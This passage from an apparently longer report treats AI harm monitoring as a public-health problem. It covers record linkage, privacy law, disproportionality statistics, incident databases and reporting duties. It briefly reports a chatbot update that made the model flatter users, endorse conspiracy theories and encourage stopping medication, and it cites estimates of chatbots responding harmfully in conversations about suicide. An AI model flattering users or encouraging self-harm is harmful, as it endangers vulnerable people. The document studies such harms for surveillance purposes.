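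## Privacy limits on linking AI use to personal records

A list of people who used an AI system can reveal a slow harm only if it is joined to records of what later happened to them, which requires an identifier that appears in both files. Danish hospitals, employers and benefits offices all use the same personal number, so a benefits agency's log of the claims it scored with software would link to hospital records almost perfectly. A chatbot company usually has an email address, perhaps a phone number, and for paying users the name on a card. Ambient exposure, such as having a claim scored by software, is therefore often easier to link than personal exposure, such as using a chatbot, even when people don't know they were exposed. Humlum and Vestergaard were able to link personal exposure because they invited workers through their official mailboxes, which tied each answer to a personal number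 from the start.

### How a linkage works

Researchers might want to know whether people go to hospital more often after a benefits agency's software flags their claims as suspicious. The usual procedure for linking the agency's records to hospital records keeps identifying details separate from the rest of the data.

1. The benefits agency sends a linkage unit the claimants' personal numbers, each with a temporary row number, and nothing about the claims. The health authority does the same for everyone in its register.
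2. The linkage unit gives each person a random code, or pseudonym, for this project only. People who appear in both lists get the same pseudonym in both. The unit then tells each sender which pseudonym belongs to which row.
3. The agency and the health authority remove the personal numbers and send the contents, such as decisions and diagnoses, to a secure server under the pseudonyms.
4. Approved researchers log in remotely and analyse the joined file, but cannot download it.
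5. Before a table leaves the server, staff or software check that no figure in it describes too few people.

In the Nordic countries, the national statistics office often links the records and runs the server, because it already holds many of the registers.

The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, recommends most of these steps as safeguards in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). In one example, an education agency holds pupils' grades and teachers' notes on their well-being. Qualified researchers may query the data remotely but may take away only aggregated results, and they need ethical approval for anything about health.

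People may still be identifiable after their names are replaced with pseudonyms. Denmark's 98 municipalities average roughly 61,000 residents. Eighty years contain 29,200 possible birth dates, so a municipality has on average about two residents for each date, or about one of each sex. Researchers therefore usually get a birth year instead of a full date. Each linked register adds more details that could single someone out, and the EDPB wants projects that combine datasets to check for this risk regularly.

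### Exact and probabilistic matching

When records include a personal number, analysts can match them exactly. Without one, they compare names, birth dates and addresses, and calculate how likely two records are to belong to the same person. For each field, they divide how often it matches between two records of the same person by how often it matches between records of two random people. The figures below are invented.

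| Field that agrees | Same person | Two random people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 97% | 1 in 29,200 | 28,324 |
| Sex | 99% | 50% | 1.98 |
| Surname that 4% of people have | 95% | 4% | 23.75 |
| Surname that 1 in 100,000 people have | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 95,000 |

If two files cover the same million people, the odds that a random pair of records belongs together are about one to a million. Agreement on birth date, sex and the common surname multiplies those odds by about 1.3 million, which makes a true match only slightly more likely than a false one. With the rare surname, the odds are about 5,300 to 1. The analyst accepts pairs whose odds exceed a chosen threshold, and raising it excludes more false matches but also loses more true ones.

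False matches give people someone else's medical history, which pulls the relative risk towards 1, as errors in the exposure record do. Missed matches can bias it in either direction. Suppose AI users and non-users both have 10 hospital admissions per 1,000, but users are younger and more often move or change their surnames. If the linkage finds 80% of users' admissions and 95% of non-users', the measured rates are 8 and 9.5 per 1,000, and the relative risk is 0.84 instead of 1. An error of this size would make a true relative risk of about 1.2 appear as 1. If the linkage missed the same share of admissions in both groups, the counts would be too low but the relative risk would be correct.

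### Matching encoded identifiers

Some organisations will not give names or personal numbers even to a linkage unit. They can first encode the identifiers with a hash function, which turns text into a string that is impractical to convert back. The same input always gives the same string, so the unit can still match records.

Hashing alone does not protect a Danish personal number. The number consists of a birth date and four more digits, which allows about 365 million combinations per century. Anyone with a laptop could hash them all and find the number behind any hash. The organisations therefore mix in a secret key that the linkage unit does not have.

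Names are another problem because a single spelling difference changes the whole hash. One solution is to break each name into pairs of adjacent letters and encode the pairs separately. "Kathrine" has seven pairs and "Katrine" six, with five in common, so their similarity is 2 × 5/(7 + 6), or about 0.77. The linkage unit can calculate nearly the same figure from the encoded names. However, common names produce common patterns, so an attacker who knows how popular each name is may be able to decode some of them. Staff also cannot check doubtful matches by eye, so it is harder to find out how many matches are wrong.

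Secure multi-party computation lets organisations analyse their combined records without creating a joined file. Each organisation splits its encrypted data among several servers, which calculate a result together without any of them seeing the records. Estonian researchers used it in 2015 to link about 600,000 education records to 10 million tax records. In principle, a chatbot company and a health authority could use it to calculate a relative risk. They would still need a shared identifier, and matching errors would still affect the result.

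### Sending the analysis to the data

Distributed networks leave the records where they are. In the FDA's Sentinel system and in DARWIN EU, which the EMA set up in 2022, the data partners first convert their records to a common format. A coordinating centre writes one program, each partner runs it on its own records, and the centre combines the totals that the partners send back.

This works for drugs because a single partner often has records of both drug use and health outcomes. An American insurer, for example, has both because it pays for prescriptions and hospital stays. With chatbots, the company has the usage records and the hospital has the diagnoses, so no partner could run the program on its own. A network of this kind suits AI that hospitals use themselves, especially if the hospitals keep logs like MedLog's.

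Privacy rules can also hide cases that are spread across partners. If 20 hospitals each have three cases and each withholds counts below five, the centre receives none of the 60 cases.

### European law in late 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of health data and several other sensitive categories of data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another, Article 9(2)(j), allows research without consent if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards. Article 89 requires researchers to use anonymous data where they can and suggests pseudonyms where they cannot. Pay and job changes are not among the sensitive categories, so a study of AI and employment faces fewer legal obstacles than one of AI and depression.

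The draft guidelines are fairly favourable to linkage. The EDPB presumes that research is compatible with an organisation's original purpose for collecting the data, but the organisation still needs a legal basis. The organisation may refuse to erase a person's data if doing so would seriously damage the research. The work must be genuine science, with qualified, independent researchers and results that others can check. A retailer's analysis of its customers for marketing does not qualify, and an AI company's unpublished study of what keeps users engaged probably would not either.

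In one example that could serve as a model for usage logs, a business school decides what to study and a loyalty-card company runs the analysis, so the school never holds the data but is still legally responsible for their use. The customers have agreed to research.

EU lawmakers may soon change the rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026. The position keeps the current definition of personal data, clarifies when a pseudonymised person counts as identifiable, and both defines scientific research and exempts it from some obligations. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still described the negotiations as upcoming and asked for scientific research to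 be defined by a project's methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation.

The EDPB is also drafting guidelines on anonymisation. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the guidelines would let the same data be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each could reasonably use to identify people. A university with no access to the key might then face fewer duties than the statistics office that holds it. But a detailed linked file might still be personal data for both, because someone could recognise a person from the details.

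The European Health Data Space will add a common procedure for research access to health data. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit, work on secure servers, and get pseudonymised records only if anonymous data are not enough. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the law has been in force since March 2025, but its rules on research use start in March 2029 for most data and March 2031 for the rest, including genomes. Detailed rules are due by March 2027, and countries outside the EU can apply to join from March 2035. People can opt out, although authorities may still use their data for some important public purposes. Payroll data and benefit decisions will mostly remain under national rules.

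### Nordic practice

The Nordic countries already have national laws of the kind Article 9(2)(j) allows. Section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act permits the use of sensitive data without consent for studies of significant importance to society, and prohibits later use for other purposes. Sweden relies on its ethical review law. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its Statistics Act lets the national statistics office share individual records with approved research institutions. Statistics Norway's *Access to microdata* rules out using these records for administrative, legal or tax purposes, so a benefits office could not use a research file to find and punish a claimant.

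Applicants for microdata need a recognised institution, a project description and a list of every variable they want, according to Statistics Norway's *When to apply for microdata*. They must explain in advance why they need each variable, which suits a study with a clear hypothesis better than a broad search for unexpected harms. Norway also has a faster route through microdata.no, an online platform where researchers can analyse whole registers without seeing any individual record.

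### The United States

The United States has no single number that researchers can use to link all of a person's records. A 1996 health law called for a national patient identifier, but since 1998 Congress has barred the federal health department from spending money on adopting one. Hospitals and insurers assign their own numbers, so researchers generally link records using names, birth dates and encoded identifiers.

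HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, covers insurers and health care providers. They may share records for research without patients' permission if a review board waives that requirement, or if they remove direct identifiers and the recipient signs an agreement. HIPAA does not cover a chatbot company that deals directly with consumers. How the company may use its logs depends mainly on its own privacy promises, consumer protection law and state laws.

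Sentinel does not ask patients for consent because it counts as public health surveillance of medical products, which HIPAA allows. Monitoring a general-purpose chatbot does not qualify. The closest American equivalent to a Nordic statistics office is the Census Bureau, which replaces Social Security numbers with its own codes and uses probabilistic matching for records that lack a Social Security number. Researchers can use its linked data in secure centres, but they need approval for each project, and the data do not include a national hospital register.

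### What privacy protection costs in detection

Small counts can identify people. If a table shows that one young translator in a small town claimed unemployment benefit, neighbours may know who it was. Statistics Norway's *Commissioned statistics* describes replacing counts below three with a dot, or rounding ones to zero and twos to three. Hiding a single cell is often not enough, because readers can work out the number from the total. If a region's three towns had 20 claims in total and two of them had 10 and 8, the third must have had 2, so the office has to hide a second cell.

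The limit is higher on microdata.no, which withholds cells with fewer than five observations, according to Hernæs and Kostøl. They counted missing cells as zero, which mixes true zeros with counts of one to four, so they compared the results with individual records to check that this did not produce their main findings.

This check matters because suppression can exaggerate a change as well as hide one. Suppose 150 towns average two cases each, 300 in all, with ordinary random variation between them. If counts below five are suppressed, the table shows only about 43 of those cases. If cases rise by half, to 450, it shows about 159. An analyst who counts the missing cells as zero would see nearly a fourfold increase. Grouping towns into regions before exporting the table would solve the problem, but would also hide a harm that affected only a few towns.

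Microdata.no's original design also required at least 1,000 people in any population and added a random error of up to 5 to each count. The error is the same every time someone requests the same count, so nobody can remove it by repeating the query and averaging the results.

Differential privacy is a more formal way of adding noise. It limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the method that produces the result. For every set of possible results S,

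P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to the count is enough to meet this limit. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1.

An excess of 20 cases could not be reliably distinguished from this noise, which adds or subtracts at least 20 about 14% of the time. An excess of 2,000 would be obvious. At ε = 1 the standard deviation is only 1.4, so an excess of 20 would also be detectable, but the privacy guarantee would be much weaker.

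Detecting slow harms requires repeated counts, and each count uses part of the privacy allowance. If 60 monthly counts of the same people share a total ε of 0.1, the simplest method gives each count an ε of 1/600, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 850. That noise would hide a monthly excess of 500. Using more efficient methods or counting each person only once, for example at a first hospital admission, would reduce the noise needed.

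These losses affect only data that leaves the server. Researchers working inside it can use exact counts for every town and month, and export only a final relative risk. Noise and suppression therefore hinder detection most on open platforms and public dashboards, where the most people could notice a problem.

### Why chat logs reveal more than prescriptions

A prescription record may reveal a serious illness, but only through a drug code, a date and a quantity. In a chat, people may explain why they stopped taking the drug, what they have not told their doctor and what they think of their employer. They also write about partners, children and colleagues, who have not agreed to have their information used.

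Removing the account name from a chat does not make it anonymous, because the text itself can identify the writer. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches about her town and people with her surname. A chatbot conversation can contain far more detail than a search.

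For most linkage studies, the company would not need to share the text of conversations. It could convert each account's history into a few fields, such as minutes per day, model version and main topics, and link only those. The topics could still be sensitive. According to the EDPB, the GDPR's special categories include information that someone could deduce from other data, so a field recording frequent conversations about self-harm would probably count as health data.

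### How consent selects the sample

Where no law authorises research on sensitive data, researchers can ask for explicit consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose that, in a population of one million adults, half use a companion app, and 15 per 1,000 users and 10 per 1,000 non-users later become depressed, a relative risk of 1.5. Sixty percent of people agree to linkage, but only 40% of the users who later become depressed do, because they have told the app things they want to keep private. The linked sample then has about 10 cases per 1,000 in both groups, so the study misses the harm.

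This bias arises only under certain patterns of refusal. If only app use or only depression affected consent, the relative risk would stay at about 1.5. Researchers cannot easily check which pattern they have, because they lack the records of those who refused. If the law allowed it, a statistics office could help by comparing hospital rates between those who consented and those who refused, and publishing only the totals.

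Consent can also expire before a slow harm appears. The EDPB describes a hospital network that collects patients' data for research and, after five years, has to ask for their consent again at a later visit. Patients who never return, including some who have become too ill or have moved away, would be missing from the data collected after that.

### Linkage without consent

Epidemiologists who defend linkage without consent argue that it protects people whom consent-based studies tend to miss, and that a pseudonymised record on a secure server poses little risk. They also point out that people are hurt when a harm goes unstudied. On this view, people owe each other a small loss of privacy, much like the one they accept when they fill in a census.

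Critics reply that patients gave their information to get treatment, and chatbot users typed theirs to get an answer. If people expect what they say to be linked to other records, they may say less, which would harm them and make the records worse. Research can also affect people who were never identified. If a study finds that heavy users of companion apps are more often off sick, an employer could turn down any applicant who mentions using one. Critics also doubt that a ban on other uses will last, since a later government could change the law while the linked data still exist.

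Both sides of the debate over linking records can cite cases in which authorities lost public trust. In 2021 the National Health Service in England planned to collect family doctors' records centrally for planning and research. More than a million people opted out within weeks, and the government postponed the scheme. Denmark had a national database of family doctors' diagnoses until a dispute in 2014 over whether it had legal permission to collect most of them. The authorities later deleted the data, which is one reason the Danish registers still lack those diagnoses. Better encryption would have helped little in either case, because the objections were about legal authority and whether anyone had properly informed patients.

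## Finding signals in reports of harm

Spontaneous reports arrive faster than linked records but don't show how many people were exposed. Drug regulators work around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares reports about one drug with reports about all others. If insomnia makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about the others, that drug may deserve investigation.

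### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 5,200 reports, and 200 of them concern one product. The event of interest appears in 20 of those 200 reports and in 100 of the 5,000 reports on other products.

| | Mentions the event | Mentions only other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other products | 100 (c) | 4,900 (d) | 5,000 |
| All reports | 120 | 5,080 | 5,200 |

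The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the reports on this product by its share of the reports on all the others:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/200) ÷ (100/5,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d)/(b × c) = (20 × 4,900)/(180 × 100) ≈ 5.4

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports in both rows.

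A high ratio can easily be due to chance if it rests on one or two reports, so analysts set further conditions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ones. A common rule for the PRR requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if the product and the event were unrelated. In this example it is about 51. Another rule, for either ratio, requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval here is 3.2 to 7.9 for the PRR and 3.3 to 9.0 for the ROR, so the example passes both rules.

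Other measures correct for small numbers in the calculation itself. Suppose an analyst would expect 0.1 reports of some combination of product and event, and one arrives. The observed count is then ten times the expected count, on the word of a single person. Shrinkage measures pull such ratios towards 1, and they pull hardest when there are few reports. One of them, the information component (IC), adds a half to both counts. *Signals of interstitial lung disease* is one of many drug studies to use it, in this form:

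IC = log₂[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

E is the number of reports expected if the product and the event were unrelated, here 200 × 120/5,200, or about 4.6. The IC is log₂(20.5/5.1), or about 2. Each unit represents a doubling, so the event appears about four times as often as expected. Analysts usually look for a lower 95% limit above zero. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* gives a formula for that limit, which comes to 1.25 here. For the single report, the shrunken ratio is 1.5/0.6, or 2.5 instead of 10. Its lower limit is about −2.5, so there is no signal.

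The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also starts from the observed count divided by the expected count. Its algorithm estimates how widely this ratio varies across all the combinations in the database, then shrinks each ratio by an amount that depends on that spread. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the EBGM from four counts alone. Analysts usually flag a combination when the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2. In practice, the choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice among these measures.

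### What a reporting ratio leaves out

A PRR of 5 does not mean that the product makes the event five times as likely, because the calculation leaves out the number of users and depends heavily on what else people report. Suppose the product is a companion app, the event is insomnia, and a price rise leads 800 users to submit billing complaints. Insomnia now accounts for 20 of 1,000 reports on the app, or 2%, so the PRR falls from 5 to 1 and the signal disappears, even though just as many users are losing sleep.

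Reports on other products can also hide a signal, an effect Cutroneo and colleagues call masking. If an older app in the same database had drawn 400 further reports, all about insomnia, the share among other products would rise to 500 of 5,400, and the PRR for the new app would be about 1.1. Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts who suspect masking to repeat the calculation without the competing reports.

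For these reasons, regulators treat a high ratio as a prompt to read the reports. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already known, whether the timing makes sense and whether the patients have something else in common. Academic papers often skip this step. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or made clinical recommendations based on ratios alone.

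Disproportionality analysis works best for rare events for which drugs are a common cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. For common illnesses with many causes, such as heart disease and cancer, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend healthcare records instead. This seriously limits the method's use for diffuse harms. If a product raised the share of its reports that mention insomnia by a tenth, the PRR would be about 1.1, well below the threshold of 2. A very large database might rule out chance as the explanation, but a small difference in reporting habits could produce the same ratio.

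### Under-reporting and measured performance

Most injuries are never reported to regulators. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. For serious or severe reactions, the median was 95%. If 6% of cases were reported, a drug that injured 50 people would produce three reports, the usual minimum for a signal.

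If people reported every reaction to every drug at the same 6% rate, the PRR would not change, because all four counts would shrink by the same proportion. But reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin come away from the body. Canada's national programme received reports on 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. If a country went from the first rate to the second, its reports would increase eighteenfold even if the number of cases stayed the same.

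Drug reactions are under-reported partly because doctors often do not recognise that a drug caused them, even when they are severe. This is likely to be the main obstacle to reporting slow harms.

Tests of drug-safety databases give mixed results. Candore and colleagues compared the signals from EudraVigilance, the European database, with a set of known adverse reactions. The system detected about 11% of the known reactions, and 13.6% of its signals matched one. Some of the other signals may have been real reactions missing from the set, but reviewers still had to look at about seven signals for each known reaction they found. Reports of non-serious reactions had grown from less than 25% of European reports to 61.6% since late 2017, but including them in the test raised the detection rate only from 10.8% to 11.2%.

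In an earlier, more encouraging test, EMA applied the PRR retrospectively to reports on 191 products whose official product information had been updated to include 532 adverse reactions. According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, statistical screening could have detected about 54% of clinically important reactions earlier than routine methods did. The two tests used different sets of reactions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that screening can alert regulators to some reactions earlier but miss many others.

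### How publicity changes the count

Pharmacovigilance researchers call the extra reports that follow publicity "notoriety bias". In the example above, suppose a news story about insomnia raises insomnia reports on the product from 20 to 60 and changes nothing else. Insomnia then accounts for 60 of 240 reports, or 25%, and the PRR rises from 5 to 12.5 although no more people have been harmed.

Publicity about one drug can also affect reports on similar drugs. After the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that caused muscle breakdown, reports of the same problem rose for other statins. Reports on a new drug may also peak in its first 18 months on the market, though not with every drug. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies found notoriety bias matters less for signal detection than researchers once thought. They suggest plotting the ratio over time to see whether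 it rose before or after the publicity.

Such a plot may still leave the cause unclear. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study of 20,854 reports, lists under-reporting, media attention and changes in the law among the influences on its counts, and says it is impossible to determine how much each contributed. AI companies release new models every few weeks under constant press coverage, so their products rarely have a quiet period to serve as a baseline.

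### AI incident databases

The two main public collections of AI harms consist largely of news reports. The AI Incident Database has editors who review submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. For example, news outlets report within hours that a robotaxi has dragged a pedestrian, but they don't report that a graduate has sent out 200 job applications and heard nothing.

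The databases also have no denominators, such as the number of people who use AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising count could mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that journalists report a larger share of what goes wrong.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared news-based counts of self-driving incidents with a mandatory record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles their cars drive each year. From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database gained at most four self-driving incidents a month, while California's record reached 22 collisions in a month. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically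 significant match. When the team used each series to classify every month by the stage the problem had reached, from rare to widespread, the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The two sources cover somewhat different incidents. The news database also includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, while the state's record includes bumps too minor for newspapers to cover. But anyone who relied on the news count would have missed several changes in the number of collisions, including one in mid-2023. Abraham and colleagues also calculated news incidents per million miles, which fell between December 2020 and November 2024 while the raw count stayed flat. They think this suggests that growth in driving accounted for the incidents, although the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

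Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that an entry in an AI incident database usually describes a news event, which may involve any AI system, whereas a drug-safety report describes one person's experience with one product. They know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI product and analyses them together.

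Without such a system, companies may learn of problems from social media. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The problem affected almost everyone, and the posts about it were entertaining. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that a fault would attract much less attention if it affected few people and was hard to show in a screenshot.

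A legal duty to report does not guarantee reports. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices, including AI software. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, found no adverse event reports in the FDA's database for 244 stand-alone AI devices, most of them for reading medical images. The devices might be unused or perfectly safe, but Hardian Health considers it far more likely that nobody reports their errors. By contrast, the maker of one radiotherapy planning program had reported small problems more than 90 times. Ranking companies by number of reports would make this one look among the most dangerous, though it may just report problems more conscientiously than most.

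Even with plenty of reports, disproportionality analysis would be harder for AI than for drugs. A drug database contains thousands of unrelated medicines, so a painkiller's side effects stand out against those of antibiotics and insulin. If a database covered only chatbots and all of them made users equally dependent, each would have a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 1 for dependence. The method would identify a chatbot that was worse than the others, but it would miss a harm that they all shared.

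### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the amount of harm and the amount of exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period it covers. Incident databases give a minimum for the amount of harm. For the best estimate, the analyst uses an authoritative count if one exists, combines partial sources if not, and asks experts as a last resort. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

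Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year involve a chatbot that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, which returned two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

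Almost all of the increase came from two of the 12 entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's decision to publish a statistic added thousands to the count. The other was based on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Of the remaining ten entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and one was a warning from a psychologists' association. Full matches in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77, but after the team removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

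The team then made a better estimate from usage data. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to all chatbots, which they estimated had 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's safety tests to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

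| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased while the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of growing exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating". When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 58.6% of simulations fit this label, 31.6% had trends too weak to classify, and 9.8% had risk per conversation rising along with exposure.

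The direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals. OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, so a failure rate of 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. If the error is the same proportion in both years, it cancels out when the analyst divides one year's total by the other's. But the error may not have stayed constant, because ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, and the estimate relied more and more on the assumption that competing chatbots behave the same way. Annual totals also don't show that nearly all of the improvement came after July 2025.

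The estimate of harmful responses also does not show how many of the people in those 4 million conversations went on to hurt themselves, or how many would have done so without a chatbot. Case series, such as one that Danish psychiatrists compiled from patients' notes, can show that such injuries occur but not how often. Mengesha and colleagues themselves say that harms this private or diffuse call for population surveys and data from the companies.

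### Groups that report more than their share

Patterns of unfair decisions, such as loan refusals, appear only when someone compares many cases. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such patterns in complaints about a single system. They compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. The test works for groups defined by any combination of characteristics, such as women under 25, and the analyst can repeat it after every new complaint.

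Suppose a group makes up 8% of a bank's loan applicants and 14% of the people who complain. It is over-represented by a factor of 14/8, or 1.75. Either the bank harms its members more often than average, or they complain more readily. The factor is the product of the two:

over-representation = relative risk × relative tendency to report

The relative risk here compares the group with the average for all applicants, not exposed people with unexposed ones. The tendency to report is the number of complaints per person harmed, also relative to the average. If the analyst assumes that the group's tendency to report is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, meaning that its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

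The conclusion depends on the assumption about reporting. If members of the group were 1.75 times as likely to complain, perhaps because a charity had helped them fill in the forms, the same complaints would be consistent with no extra harm. An analyst cannot tell from the complaints alone which assumption is right, and would have to check a sample of decisions or survey people who did not complain.

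Dai and colleagues tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports from 2021 in the order they arrived. Every version of the test identified men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. Depending on the version, the alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed between 8 May and 6 June, around the time the vaccine became available to most of them. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

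This was easier than finding an unknown harm, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received a vaccine, by multiplying the vaccination figures for age and sex. The result still shows that reports can quickly identify the right group when the harm is rare and follows its cause within days.

Dai and colleagues ran their second test on 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. No complaints database existed, so they simulated one from the records of about 183,000 refused applicants. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were at a healthy level relative to income. Such a refusal could still be justified, since lenders also consider factors such as credit history. The simulations used 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and three assumptions about who complains. The results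 below are averages, at two thresholds for over-representation, for the version of the test that they found best balanced speed and accuracy.

| Who complains | Threshold 1.2: complaints needed | True relative risk | Threshold 1.8: complaints needed | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly financially healthy applicants | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
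| Mostly financially weak applicants | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The relative risks are for the first group the test identified. In every case, that group did have a higher rate of harmful refusals, even when most complaints came from people whose refusals did not count as harmful. With a stricter threshold, the test identified groups with a higher risk but needed roughly 10 to 25 times as many complaints, which a small benefits office might never receive.

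The method requires a known population, so it suits ambient exposure. A bank or benefits agency has a list of everyone whose case it decided, whereas a chatbot company may not know its users' age or sex. The test also detects only differences between groups. If a new screening program wrongly refused an extra 0.5% of claims in every group, no group would be over-represented and the test would miss the harm.

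### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The Commission has proposed delaying this duty, among others, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

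The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Some slow harms could meet this definition. A hiring filter that turned away older applicants for years might breach anti-discrimination law, and a severe depression might count as serious harm to health. Ordinary job losses, lower earnings and the gradual loss of skills do not qualify.

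Proof is the bigger obstacle for diffuse harms. The duty in Article 73 depends on the provider finding a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. When a program adds 2,000 wrongful refusals to 20,000 that would have happened anyway, no individual refusal meets that standard. A study of linked records might establish that the program was responsible, but Article 73 does not require anyone to do such a study. The monitoring required by Article 72 also leaves the data with the provider.

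American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a few companies and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that contributed to 500 separate deaths over five years would not reach that threshold.

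Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. They also note that neither the EU nor the state laws require authorities to publish the individual reports. Outside researchers therefore could not fill in a two-by-two table even if companies reported everything the laws cover.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a broader American system in which companies would have to report a short list of severe events, while reports of lesser harms would be voluntary. They argue that a wide, vaguely worded duty to report would discourage companies from taking part or flood the regulator with poor reports. The European drug data support part of this argument, since a large increase in reports of minor reactions barely improved detection. But reports of most slow harms would be voluntary and would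 depend on someone suspecting a cause that may lie years in the past.

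## Repeated testing of linked records

In active surveillance, an analyst counts an outcome among exposed people, compares the count with the number expected without the exposure, and repeats the comparison as new records arrive. The best-documented system of this kind is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with four health plans in 1990. In 2005 it began checking new vaccines for harm every week.

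### The weekly cycle

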